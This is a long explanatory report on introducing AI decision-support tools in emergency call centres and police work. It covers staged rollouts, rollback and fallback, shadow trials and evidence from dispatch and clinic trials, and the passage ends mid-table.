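# Introducing AI Decision-Support Tools in Public-Safety Agencies: Staged Rollout, Rollback and Return to Human Work

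## What the tools do and why agencies introduce them in stages

Public-safety agencies are the police, fire and ambulance services of a city or county and the centres that answer its emergency calls. Many of them in the United States now use AI decision-support tools, which classify, rank, transcribe, draft or recommend while a person remains responsible for the action. An automated voice on a routine phone line also counts, so long as people remain responsible for the service. Jefferson County, Colorado, has used AI in its call centre since December 2022, according to CISA, the US federal agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure. By November 2026, 24 of Utah's 28 emergency call centres were using AI to answer calls, according to FOX 13's *New AI system to field non-emergency calls in the Salt Lake Valley*. The Salt Lake Valley centre had scheduled its own launch for 4 December, according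 to KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*.

A wrong output from one of these tools can delay an ambulance or put an innocent person in a cell. The common advice is therefore to start with a few places, users or tasks, review the evidence, and only then decide whether to extend the tool's use. How much harm this prevents depends mainly on how errors are discovered.

### The path of an emergency call

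Dauphin County's *What Happens When I call 911?* describes how the Pennsylvania county handles emergency calls. A call to 911, the American emergency number, goes to the answering centre for the caller's area, where a telecommunicator (a call-taker or dispatcher) sees a phone number and a location on a map. The location is an address for a landline but only an approximate GPS position for a mobile phone. Over 80% of the county's 911 calls come from mobiles, so the telecommunicator has to verify the location every time. The telecommunicator then asks scripted questions from a protocol of the International Academy of Emergency Dispatch, so that all callers get the same standard of questioning. A second telecommunicator assigns crews through computer-aided dispatch (CAD), the software centres use to log calls and assign vehicles, while the first often stays on the line to give instructions.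 Crews report back from the scene, and the centre sends more or less help as the situation changes.

*Introduction to the Types of 911 Professionals and Their Roles* explains that call-taking and dispatching are separate jobs in larger centres, while one person may do both in small ones. Both jobs must be done quickly. The City of Tucson's *2022 Annual Report* gives the standard as answering 90% of calls within 15 seconds, and callers whose problem is not life-threatening may have to queue when the centre is busy.

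### Where AI enters

Centres commonly begin with the non-emergency line, which takes noise complaints, lost property reports and questions about warrants. The same people often answer this line and 911, so a long conversation about overgrown grass occupies someone who could be taking an emergency call. WVTF's *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?* (2026) describes this shared staffing in Norfolk, Virginia, and Police1's *How San Diego County uses AI to answer non-emergency calls* describes it in San Diego County. The software asks what the caller wants, then answers the question, takes down details or transfers that single case to a person, which is called a handoff.

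The tools appear to reduce staff workload. *AI-Driven Transformation in 9-1-1 Operations* (2025), from the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), reports a reduction of up to 40% in non-emergency calls in Jefferson County. An earlier NTIA fact sheet, *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Monterey County's system received 9,635 calls in April 2024 and resolved 2,920 of them without a call-taker. These figures measure work taken off staff, not how many of the 2,920 callers got the right answer.

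Transcription software turns an emergency caller's speech into text as they talk, and translation software does the same across languages. Nashville has used live transcription since June 2024. CISA says AI translation has made call processing 70% faster in New Orleans and elsewhere by removing the need for an outside translator. However, the New Orleans director had earlier told NTIA that his centre still relied on translators and used the software for the first minutes, before they joined. Transcripts are also used for keyword alerts. In Hamilton County, Tennessee, certain words in a call alert a supervisor, who can then listen in.

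Triage prompts go further because they can affect what help the caller receives. Software from Corti, a Danish company, has processed all of the Seattle Fire Department's 911 medical calls since 2023, as Beekman (2026) reported in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*. When the caller's words and tone fit certain patterns, a message on the dispatcher's screen suggests transferring the call to a nurse line in Texas run by the city's ambulance contractor. The nurse may give advice, arrange virtual care, book a ride to a clinic or order an ambulance. The fire chief stressed to the city council that the dispatcher decides whether to transfer the call.

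Dispatch recommendations help with the next step, choosing who gets the vehicle. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial at two Swedish sites, covering times when patients needing an ambulance outnumbered the ambulances available. Dispatchers prioritised half of the patients with the help of a risk score and the other half in the usual way.

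Two other kinds of tool serve mainly the police. Gunshot detectors and licence-plate cameras send alerts that may start a response without a call. After an incident, drafting software turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report. The Los Angeles Police Department has bought such a tool as part of a $235 million contract with Axon and will require officers to review each draft before they submit it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego looks at using AI to help officers write police reports*. The software appeals to police because it could save time. The police chief of Chula Vista, near San Diego, estimated that officers spend three to five hours of a shift writing reports.

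### What a wrong output does, and when anyone notices

In a rollout, the consequences of an error and how long it goes unnoticed matter more than the technology inside the tools. The most serious error in a call centre is a missed emergency, where the centre treats a call needing urgent help as less urgent or sends it elsewhere.

| Tool | A typical wrong output | What it can lead to | When it is likely to surface |
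|---|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency answering | A caller who needs an officer gets a web link | No response, or a late one | Minutes to days, if the caller rings back |
| Transcription, translation | A wrong street name or symptom | Crew at the wrong place, wrong category | Often within the call, because a person is still talking to the caller |
| Triage prompt | A suggestion to send a sick patient to a nurse line | A missed emergency | Hours to never, unless the agency follows up the patient |
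| Dispatch recommendation | The sicker of two patients ranks second | A longer wait for that patient | Rarely from one case; only from outcomes across many |
| Camera or sensor alert | The wrong car or person | A stop or an arrest | At once for the person; weeks for the agency |
| Draft police report | A false or missing detail | A wrong charge, a damaged case | Months later, in court |

An error in Craighead County, Arkansas, falls at the quick end of this range. Taylor reported in *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%* that the county's answering system told some callers who had been in car crashes to file a report online, although the county sends an officer to any crash. A dispatcher said this happened when the county had just started using the system. Dispatchers there report such errors to administrators, who fix them or refer them to the programmer.

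Seattle has been slow to learn whether its AI prompts for dispatchers help patients. In 2022 the fire department exempted ambulances ordered by the nurse line from the contractor's time standards and stopped tracking them. That year a 71-year-old woman waited more than ten hours for one. A councilmember pointed out that the city cannot know whether her wait was unusual. AI played no part in her case, since the prompts began in 2023, but a patient whom a dispatcher now transfers to the nurse line on a mistaken prompt enters the same untracked queue. In May 2026 the department had no figures to share on whether the prompts improved outcomes, and in September officials said the University of Washington was evaluating them.

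The justice system can also be slow to correct errors made by police tools. The Los Angeles Times describes a San Diego man who spent nearly a month in jail after a camera system misidentified him, although he knew of the error on the first day. When AI drafts a police report, even the person concerned may not know that it contains an error. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former officer, found AI-generated reports significantly less accurate, and he points out that prosecutors, defence lawyers and juries rely on the document months after the event.

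Missed prompts are harder to catch than false alarms. Officers who respond to a false gunshot alert find no sign of a shooting and can report the error. When a triage tool fails to show a prompt it should have, the screen looks the same as it does on a routine call.

### Staged rollout, rollback and fallback

A staged rollout introduces a tool to a few places, users or tasks first and extends it only after a decision based on evidence. The first live stage is the pilot, which is limited in place, task and time. A gate between stages is a decision point where the agency expands, holds or stops the rollout according to conditions it wrote in advance. A schedule that moves the tool to a second district after a month, whatever happens in the first, has phases but no gate. Agencies divide the work in different ways. Westcomm Regional Dispatch in Massachusetts has announced a phased rollout for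 its non-emergency calls (Firehouse, *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls*, 2026), while New Orleans limits its voice agent by task, to surges of calls about one incident (OPCD, *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies*, 2026).

Rollback means withdrawing a tool or version and restoring the earlier technical system. Fallback means people doing the work by another method while the tool is unavailable or not trusted. An agency that confuses the two, which is easy to do, may find when a tool fails that it has only one of them.

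Suppose a county updates its answering software on a Tuesday, and the new version treats reports of a gas smell as billing questions. Rollback means reinstalling Monday's version, which is possible only if the county kept that version with its settings and it still connects to the phone system and to CAD. Fallback means sending every call on the line to human call-takers, which requires enough people on shift who still know the work. A county that scrapped its old phone menu can still send calls to people, but it has no earlier system to restore. If a county kept the menu but let its call-taking posts lapse, it may restore the menu within the hour and still have nobody to answer calls in the meantime. With either measure, somebody still has to find the callers already sent to the billing office and ring them back.

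### Three reasons to start small

Tests before launch can measure the software, but they don't show how staff and callers will react to it. A triage tool can pick the right patients from a thousand recordings and still do no good if dispatchers learn to ignore its messages, and even a modest error rate can do harm if they accept every one. There is little research on live use. The scoping review *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* found five studies of dispatch support: three built and validated models on past data, one compared a language model's answers with experts' on scenarios, and one was a prospective randomised trial. In a related field, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial in Copenhagen that measured whether dispatchers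 recognised a cardiac arrest when the software alerted them. Callers are even less predictable than dispatchers, and may shout, hang up, or describe a crash in words that sound like a request for paperwork. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, recommends pilots for this reason and cites Denver, which ran Corti's software on past calls and would use it on live ones only if it worked.

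A small start also exposes fewer people to a fault nobody knows about yet. People cite this reason most readily, but it needs checking against the arithmetic below before anyone relies on it.

A small rollout is also easier to reverse. One district can return to its old routine over a weekend, but by the time a whole city uses a tool, it will have retrained its staff, rewritten its procedures and signed contracts. The Ministry for Regulation's *Grow as you learn*, guidance for regulators in New Zealand, warns that scaling up too early creates governance risks that are hard to undo, and says managers should be able to stop each pilot without disrupting core functions. The guidance concerns office work, where pausing a pilot creates a backlog. Emergency calls can't wait, so the advice is both harder to follow and more important on an emergency line. Seattle's nurse line illustrates how changes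 become harder to reverse. The fire chief told Beekman that restoring time standards would need the ambulance company's agreement, and that the company had signed a new five-year contract the year before.

### How many errors a small start prevents

If a city handles 1,000 calls a day across ten equal districts, a tool that wrongly downgrades 2 more calls per 1,000 than staff did before would add 2 errors a day citywide. In a single district, with 100 calls a day, it would add one error every five days on average.

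If someone finds the fault after 14 days, the tool will have produced 28 errors in citywide use but 2.8 in a single district, so starting small prevents nine-tenths of the harm.

Now suppose that nobody notices the fault until ten errors have accumulated, because a single error looks like bad luck. Citywide use would reach ten errors in 5 days and a pilot in one district would take 50, but the same number of people would be harmed.

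The two results differ because the first is based on the assumption that a single district would also find the fault on day 14. Staff there would have to recognise it from about three errors, compared with 28 citywide, so they would have to examine each case far more closely. A warning from the supplier or another city could also reveal the fault, and its timing would not depend on how many calls the tool had handled. Without such a warning, a small start reduces harm only if staff check cases more closely than they would in a full rollout.

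National standards call for centres to review at least 2% of calls, according to *Long Beach to use new AI program to review 911 dispatch calls* (Buono, 2026). If reviewers in the example city pick 2% of calls at random, they have a 1 in 50 chance of seeing any given error, so on average it takes 50 errors for them to find the first one. That many errors take 25 days to occur citywide and 250 days in a single district.

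The remedy need not cost more staff time. Two per cent of 1,000 calls is 20 reviews a day. If the agency spends all 20 on the pilot district, reviewers hear 20% of its calls, and the first error turns up after 5 errors on average instead of 50. The wait is still 25 days, but a tenth as many people have come to harm. If they hear all 100 of the district's calls, the first error reaches them after about 5 days. (One error is rarely enough to stop a tool; how many are is a matter of statistical thresholds.)

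These figures hold only if a reviewer who hears a bad downgrade recognises it. That may be impossible from the recording alone if the patient sounded well and collapsed an hour later. In such cases, following up with ambulance crews or hospitals reveals more than listening to more calls. Software can raise the share of calls under review to 100%, as Long Beach plans, but the program there scores the dispatcher's tone, follow-up questions and judgment, and supervisors listen to the calls that it flags. They may never hear a downgrade that the program rates as well handled. Lake County, Indiana, keeps a staff member checking its voice assistant, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*. The assistant took more than 35,000 calls in six months, roughly 190 a day, so the usefulness of this check depends largely on the share of calls that the staff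 member hears.

### The cost of delay

Officials and suppliers object strongly to this caution because, if the tool works, every month of delay withholds it from people who need it. NTIA calls AI "a present-day necessity" for 911 centres and urges swift action. Besides shortening queues, AI could help dispatchers recognise cardiac arrests. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, dispatchers fail to recognise up to 25% of cardiac arrests outside hospital during the first call, and those patients lose the chance of a bystander resuscitating them with the dispatcher's coaching. A tool that closed part of that gap would save lives every day it was used, and a pilot in one of ten districts would leave the other nine without it.

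A simple formula makes the trade explicit. Let q be the probability that the tool causes net harm, h the harm per day if it does, and b the benefit per day if it does not. A day of use is worth (1 − q)b − qh on average, and a day of waiting is worth nothing. Waiting is better when qh is larger than (1 − q)b, which is to say when

q > b / (b + h).

If a tool would avert one serious outcome every ten days when it helps (b = 0.1) and cause four in the same period when it harms (h = 0.4), the threshold is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. An agency that puts the chance of net harm at 10% should go ahead, since each day of waiting leads to 0.05 more serious outcomes on average. At 30%, each day of waiting prevents the same number. The threshold depends only on the ratio of h to b. It is one half if harm and benefit are equal, and one tenth if the harm is nine times the benefit.

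The objection is sound, and it may settle the matter for a tool that could do little harm, such as one that gives out the opening hours of the fingerprinting office. But the formula compares a day of use with a day of waiting and leaves out learning. If staff find and reverse faults early, full rollout is better than the formula suggests, so good monitoring and quick rollback are reasons for a bolder rollout as well as safeguards. If the alternative is a year's wait, and under full rollout the agency would discover and withdraw a harmful tool in 14 days, the harm is limited to 14 × 0.4 = 5.6, while a good tool brings a benefit of 365 × 0.1 = 36.5 over the year. Waiting is then better only if q exceeds 36.5/42.1, or about 0.87.

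A short pilot also sacrifices much less of a good tool's benefit than a year's wait. In this example, q is still 0.1, and the agency runs the tool in one district for 14 days, with checks close enough to expose a harmful tool by the end. If the tool is good, the other nine districts miss the chance to avert 0.9 × 0.1 × 14 = 1.26 serious outcomes. Weighted by the 90% chance that the tool is good, the expected loss is 1.13. If the tool is harmful, the pilot causes 0.56 serious outcomes, while full rollout would have caused 0.4 a day until somebody found the fault. The pilot therefore has the better expected result if finding the fault under full rollout would have taken more than about 30 days. In the city that reviewed 2% of its calls, reviewers took 25 days on average to find their first error, so a month or more is a fair guess. This argument does not support a pilot without close checks,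 which would delay the benefits of a good tool while teaching the agency little.

Averages can hide harm to particular groups. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reported that a 2019 memo had warned Seattle of possible AI bias linked to accents, disabilities and race, and that the warning had not been addressed when the fire department began using the technology on live medical calls. A tool could have a net benefit for the city yet serve callers with strong accents worse than the old service did, and a single value each of b and h for the whole population would not show this.

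Finally, rollback cannot undo some harms. An agency should give a death or a month in jail a heavy weight in h, but the formula still lets enough good days offset a bad one, as if the agency could later reverse the loss. Where a likely error would cause such harm, an agency has grounds to wait even when q is below the threshold, or to start with a task whose worst mistake can be fixed by a second phone call.

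## Testing on past calls and alongside live staff

An agency can learn a lot about a tool before any caller depends on it. The usual order is to watch how staff do the job now, measure how well they do it, run the tool on recorded calls, run it on live calls with its output hidden, and then show the output to a few trained users.

| Step | Data it needs | Faults it can expose | Faults it leaves hidden |
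|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Several shifts beside the staff, nights included | A tool aimed at the wrong step, or one that interrupts at a bad moment | Anything about accuracy |
| Baseline | Months of call records linked to outcomes | A service that already does well, so that there is little to gain; groups it serves badly | Everything specific to the tool |
| Replay of recordings | Past calls with a trustworthy correct answer | Missed emergencies, false alarms, weak results for some callers | Slowness, outages, staff reactions |
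| Shadow trial | A live feed, a store of hidden outputs, later outcomes | Outages, delays, too many alerts, changes in the calls since the recordings | Whether staff notice the output or believe it |
| A few trained users | A comparison group and a log of what each user saw and did | Ignored alerts, longer calls, workarounds | Rare errors; habits that form after the test ends |

### Watching the work and measuring it

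Before anyone had built a tool, Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026) studied how staff worked in a control room in Cwmbran, Wales, for *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*. One clinician and one allocator there decide when to send an intensive-care team by helicopter or car. They monitor nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day to find the 15 or so that need such a team. The researchers attended training days and watched several shifts, taking notes by hand and using the written procedures only as a guide. Most of the exchanges they recorded were between the clinician and the allocator, and many were unprompted updates. A tool that kept each of them looking at a separate screen could cut off that talk, and no accuracy test would reveal the loss. The researchers identified three decision steps and judged the first the most promising for unobtrusive help, though a trial would still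 have to confirm this.

The baseline should use the same measures that the agency will later apply to the tool, such as the share of emergencies that staff recognise, the time they take and the number of calls they send to the wrong place. The Swedish trial of a risk score by Spangler and colleagues shows why a baseline should also be compared with chance. When several patients were waiting for the next free ambulance, dispatchers working without the score sent the ambulance to the sickest patient in 62.5% of cases. Choosing at random would have achieved 55.7%, partly because the researchers counted ties as correct, so unaided dispatchers did less than seven percentage points better than chance.

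A baseline measured before a trial can mislead. Before the trial, dispatchers picked the sickest patient 65.3% of the time. Those using the score during the trial did so 68.3% of the time, which was 3 percentage points better than the earlier figure but 5.8 points better than colleagues working without the score over the same period. An agency should keep measuring unaided work for as long as the test runs.

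### Replaying recorded calls

Denver replayed past calls for its STAR programme, which sends behavioural health workers and paramedics to people in distress. According to the Policing Project, the aim was to find calls that STAR could have taken. If police went to a call, however, a replay can't show how a STAR visit would have ended. If officers found a weapon, the call was probably unsuitable for STAR, but a quiet police visit is weaker evidence that an unarmed team would have managed.

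The recordings may also have been deleted. Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, tested a model on calls to the emergency medical centre in Bergen, Norway. The centre deletes its audio after three years, and the researchers had recordings from 2019 but none from 2018. An agency that plans a replay should agree early with its lawyers on which recordings it may keep.

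The Bergen model combines a transcript of the call with the patient's hospital history and prescriptions. On 2,980 test calls, it had a sensitivity of 81.0% (the share of strokes it caught) and a specificity of 79.6% (the share of other calls it correctly left alone). At the same threshold, most of its alerts on live calls would be false, because strokes are much rarer there than in the test set. The researchers assembled a set in which 684 calls, or 23%, were strokes. The centre takes about 56,000 medical calls a year, and the study counted 1,164 stroke patients over two years, so about 1 in 100 ordinary calls is a stroke. Out of 10,000 ordinary calls, the model would catch 81 of the 100 strokes and flag 20.4% of the other 9,900, which is about 2,020 false alarms. About 1 in 26 alerts would therefore be right, compared with more than half in the test set. Anyone reading a supplier's replay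 results should ask what share of the test calls were emergencies and redo this calculation with the local share.

Agencies most want to know whether the tool catches cases that staff miss, but there is usually little evidence on this. Iversen and colleagues found 14 strokes that the operators had not suspected, and the model flagged 9 of them. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 87%.

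It also matters which calls the developers used for training and testing. The Bergen team divided its calls into three parts, trained the model on two and tested it on the third, then repeated this with each part as the test set. This kept the training and test calls separate, but all the calls came from one centre and the same two years. In *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting*, Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues (2019) trained on records from 2016 and 2017 and tested on records from 2018. This is closer to real use, because a working tool always handles calls made after those it was trained on. Neither design shows how well a model works in another city. The scoping review *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* covered 11 studies that developed models, and none of them tested its model on independent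 data, so a buyer's replay of its own past calls may be the first such test.

### What counts as the correct answer

Comparing the tool with the code that the original call-taker entered is the quickest way to score a replay, but a poor one, because it treats every call-taker's mistake as correct. Suppose 10,000 recorded calls contain 100 emergencies, and call-takers coded 80 of them correctly. Tool A flags exactly those 80. Tool B flags 75 of them and 15 of the 20 that call-takers missed. A gets a perfect score against the codes, while B catches only 94% and appears to raise 15 false alarms. But when the tools are scored against what was actually wrong with the patients, A catches 80% of the emergencies and B catches 90%, so an agency that relied on the codes would buy the wrong tool.

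The ambulance crew's findings on arrival are better evidence, because the crew can examine the patient, but collecting them takes preparation. *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers* drew on a 2015 project in which Swedish ambulance crews graded each patient before giving further care and reported the grade to the dispatch organisation, a link that Sweden had not routinely made. A centre whose CAD records are not connected to ambulance records will need to link them before it can use crew findings for scoring.

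Later outcomes can add a diagnosis, but some are poor markers of urgency. A study from Singapore, *Building a Machine Learning-based Ambulance Dispatch Triage Model for Emergency Medical Services*, rejects transport to hospital as a yes-or-no sign of severity because it is neither accurate nor objective. The response can also change the outcome, since a patient whom a fast crew treats well may look in the records like someone who never needed a fast crew. The Swedish trial avoided much of this problem by combining the first vital signs that the crew recorded into a standard severity score. The developers had trained the model on other outcomes, such as hospital admission and transport with lights and sirens, so the score did not favour the software over the dispatchers.

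Missing outcomes are the hardest part, because there is no examination to record when no crew visits the patient. In the Swedish trial, crews' records lacked between 11% and 14% of the vital signs, and hospital records reduced the gap to under 5%. A centre that refers callers to a nurse line or a website has a larger gap, and missed emergencies are likely to be among those callers. Ringing back a random sample of them, or tracing them in hospital records, is slow, but without it a replay will overstate the performance of any tool that refers callers elsewhere. Transcripts and draft police reports are easier to test because a reviewer can check them against the recording, although someone must listen to all of it to find what the software left out.

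### Results for each group of callers

Suppose a replay contains 500 emergencies, 450 from fluent English speakers and 50 from callers with limited English. If the tool misses 18 in the larger group and 10 in the smaller, it catches 94% overall but misses 4% of emergencies among fluent speakers and 20% among callers with limited English. Agencies should split the results at least by language, accent, disability, call type and hour, and compare each figure with how staff perform for the same group. If call-takers already miss 30% of emergencies among callers with limited English, a tool that misses 20% could be an improvement. Human listeners can also struggle to recognise emergencies. *Features of Emergency Medical System calls* (Kirby, Voss and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 32 studies on what in a call helps or hinders dispatchers in recognising a cardiac arrest.

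Each split covers a different way a tool can fail. Accent and speech impairment mainly affect transcription, and transcription errors carry through to every later step. In the Bergen data, trouble speaking or finding words was the only factor associated with correct handling of a stroke. An operator can hear slurred speech as a symptom, but transcription software may turn it into a plausible wrong word. Call type matters because a model that handles chest pain well may have been trained on few drownings. Time of day matters because calls at three in the morning come from different people than calls at noon and reach a smaller staff.

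Some tests leave out whole groups of people. The Bergen researchers, following their ethics committee, excluded anyone under 18 and calls about pregnancy, childbirth, gynaecology or psychiatry. The Swedish trial accepted only adults with a valid Swedish personal identity number, which excludes most tourists. The Swedish team checked whether a patient's age or sex predicted severity beyond what the score already captured, and found that neither did. Two of the 41 complaint categories did: fever and difficulty breathing. The check was sound, but it cannot cover people outside the sample. Until an agency has tested the tool on an excluded group, it should leave that group's calls to staff.

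Most dispatch systems probably don't record a caller's accent or disability. A centre can find some of these callers through interpreter bills and relay-service logs, and reviewers can label others as they listen. For small groups, the search also has to cover a longer period. A centre may have to go back several years to collect 50 emergency calls from Vietnamese speakers.

### Running the tool with its output hidden

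In a shadow trial, the tool receives live calls at full volume, and a database stores what it would have displayed. This exposes faults that tests on recordings cannot. Blomberg and colleagues tested cardiac arrest alerts on live calls in Copenhagen. The service received 226,130 calls during the trial, but the model processed only 169,049, missing a quarter of them, because the servers were too small. A short shadow trial at full volume would probably have revealed this before any dispatcher used the tool.

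A shadow trial also shows how many alerts staff would get per shift. The Copenhagen model flagged 5,847 calls in 16 months, or roughly 12 a day across the whole service, which dispatchers could reasonably handle. At the rate worked out above, the Bergen model would flag more than 30 of the centre's roughly 150 daily calls.

Before testing a tool with its output hidden from staff, the agency should settle an ethical problem. The tool will sometimes be right when a staff member is wrong, and nobody will see the alert. This happened in a Kenyan trial described below, where software running in shadow raised several alerts about a young adult with chest pain who later died. A supervisor could read the most serious hidden alerts within minutes and step in where needed. The agency would then have to count those cases separately, since staff did not handle them unaided.

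### Why accurate alerts changed little in Copenhagen

Blomberg and colleagues then measured the effect of showing dispatchers the output. Their model recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second of a call. Once the probability passed a threshold, the system randomly either showed an alert on the dispatcher's main screen or only logged it. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician at once.

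The trial randomised 5,242 of the flagged calls. The researchers then removed 4,588, mostly because the national registry showed no cardiac arrest, and compared the remaining 654. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) when they saw alerts and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they did not. From these counts, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 points worse to 7 points better with alerts, so the trial did not demonstrate a benefit but could not rule out a useful one. Both groups took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest, and they began coaching callers in resuscitation about equally often, in 64.8% of cases with alerts and 61.9% without.

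The software's sensitivity was 84.1% in the earlier replay of recorded calls and 85.0% on live calls, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. The replay predicted the software's sensitivity well, but it did not show how little effect the alerts would have.

Part of the explanation is that most alerts for real cardiac arrests went to calls where the dispatcher needed no help. The trial included only flagged calls, and dispatchers without alerts recognised 90.5% of the arrests in those calls. The alerts could therefore have raised recognition by at most 9.5 percentage points, but the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10.

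The dispatchers also had reason to doubt the alerts, since more than four in five were false. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the tool did not explain how it reached its conclusions, and Blomberg and colleagues wrote that they should have trained the dispatchers more. In 22 cases the dispatcher did not recognise a real arrest even though an alert was on the screen. The trial cannot show how much each of these causes contributed. Acting on every alert in both groups would have added 54 recognised arrests, but it would also have sent the full cardiac arrest response to 1,519 more calls that did not need it, about 28 for each extra arrest. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many ambulances the city can spare.

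### What the Swedish trial adds

The scoping review found only two randomised trials in dispatch, one from Copenhagen and one from Sweden. It rated one at high risk of bias and had some concerns about the other. The Swedish trial covered 1,245 situations in which patients were competing for an ambulance. Dispatchers sent it to the patient with the highest risk score 80.9% of the time when they could see the scores, compared with 54.0% when they could not. This is still evidence against concluding from the Copenhagen trial that dispatchers simply ignore such tools.

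The Copenhagen alert interrupted a conversation, whereas the Swedish dispatcher pressed a button to compare patients when an ambulance was free and there was a choice to make. This difference may explain why one tool had more influence than the other, but the trials also differed in task, staff and patients. A nurse had given all the Swedish patients a low priority, so the Swedish result does not extend to the most urgent calls.

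The gain of 5.8 points was barely statistically significant, and Spangler and colleagues warn that changing only the random seed used to fill in missing vital signs can determine whether it is significant. They also stopped before reaching the planned 1,500 situations because one of them needed to finish a doctoral thesis.

The researchers estimate that dispatchers would have picked the sickest patient in 72.2% of cases, instead of 68.3%, if they had always followed the score. Their overrides therefore did slightly more harm than good on average. This does not justify forbidding overrides, because staff who accept every output unchecked (automation bias) will not notice when the tool fails. The tool used a colour to show the model's confidence, which was meant to help dispatchers decide when to disagree. The model was right more often when its confidence was high (78.5% against 67.4%), but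 dispatchers followed it about equally often either way.

The trial also shows how staff can distort a test. The group with the score had 660 situations and the group without it had 585, and the researchers suspect that some dispatchers pressed the button again when no score appeared. They had foreseen this and programmed the system to give the same patients the same assignment, but dispatchers could get around the rule by adding another patient to the comparison. Of 1,845 situations, the researchers excluded 350 in which the dispatcher made a new comparison before sending any ambulance. Any agency that shows a tool to some staff and hides it from others should expect people who like the tool to try to get access to it.

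### Penda's trial in Kenya

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tested a tool called AI Consult at nearly every stage of the sequence. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The tool sends the clinician's notes to an OpenAI large language model, which looks for errors. The results call for some caution because OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

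The first version, in 2024, answered only when a clinician clicked a button. Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases, scoring each response from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). They gave 64 responses a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and could not assess one. None of the 99 scored responses was harmful, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 30 visits a day in a chain that sees 1,000 patients daily. The audit also found correct advice that clinicians had not followed, and they used the tool in only about 60% of visits. Penda rebuilt the tool to run in the background, with a green tick for no concern, a yellow bell for advice and a red pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge.

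From January to April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics and ran the tool in shadow mode for the other half. Randomising within clinics mostly cancelled out neighbourhood differences, although one clinician thought that users' better notes were influencing colleagues without the tool. A dispatch centre with a dozen call-takers would do better to randomise by call, as in Copenhagen and Sweden, because with six people in each group, one unusually good call-taker can decide the result.

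Testing before launch missed a serious fault, which Penda's staff found when they sat with clinicians at every clinic. The tool was too slow to be useful, because response times rose sharply with the number of simultaneous requests. Engineers rewrote the code and brought the average response time below three seconds. This fault and Copenhagen's undersized servers are strong reasons for a dispatch centre to load-test a tool at the call volume of its busiest night.

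During the first month, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, about the same as in the shadow group. Penda then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and showed each clinician how often they left warnings unresolved. The rate fell to about 20%, while the shadow group stayed at 40%. Independent physicians, who did not know which visits had involved the tool, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the weeks after coaching began. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors had been 4%, which could have been chance. An agency that judged the tool on that month might have dropped it, and one that adopted the software without the coaching might see no more than the first month's effect.

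These gains were in the quality of written records, and the physicians who judged them often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Patients' own reports showed no clear change. After eight days, 3.8% of those treated with the tool did not feel better, against 4.3% without it, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. Median visit length also rose from 13.0 to 16.4 minutes. A clinic can absorb three more minutes, but on an emergency call the same delay could outweigh the benefit, so a dispatch trial has to measure delays as well as errors.

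An infant with low oxygen died after being seen by a clinician who had the tool. The software had raised red alerts, but Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen them, because early in the rollout alerts did not appear reliably and the system did not record whether anyone had acknowledged them. A dispatch call centre should therefore log, from the first live call, when each alert appeared, on whose screen, and what that person did next.

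### Rehearsing on simulated callers

Staff can also first use AI in training, where no caller is at risk. In Nashville, software plays a 911 caller for trainees and then marks how well they followed the protocol. Chen and Ma (2026), in *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI*, report that they delivered a minimal version within a month and tried it on 18 workstations, then added groups in steps until it had 190 users after six months. The software had no connection to live calls, and staff could opt out.

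The designers had assumed that more types of incident would make better training, but when the centre's trainers tried the prototype, they found that variety among callers mattered more. A calm native speaker and a panicked caller with little English demand different skills from the call-taker, even if both are reporting a heart attack. The team built 100 caller profiles that vary in age, emotion, language and vulnerability. An agency could also use simulated callers like these to test a call-answering tool on combinations that are rare in its recordings, though a synthetic accent is weak evidence of how well the tool will handle a real one.

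Every later stage depends on error reports, and the simulator also showed that some of them are wrong. Trainees could report a fault at any time, and in 28% of reports the recording showed that the trainee had made the mistake. One trainee insisted that the system had failed to credit an address check, but the trainee had asked for the address without verifying it. Quality-assurance staff therefore compared each report with the recording and the logs before developers changed anything. With a live tool, this check keeps developers from loosening a correct rule to please users. It also documents the real faults, which were the majority in Nashville, so that developers can act on them.

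Chen and Ma have not yet measured whether trainees who practise on the simulator handle real calls better.

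## Choosing the first places and limiting what the tool may do

A tool that has passed all of these tests will still have undiscovered faults, so agencies restrict its use in the first live stage. Each kind of restriction protects callers from some faults but prevents the agency from discovering others.

| Restriction | What it protects against | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| One district | A fault that reaches the whole city | Other districts' street names, languages and hospitals |
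| One shift | Errors at times when few experienced staff are present | Nights, weekends and shift changes |
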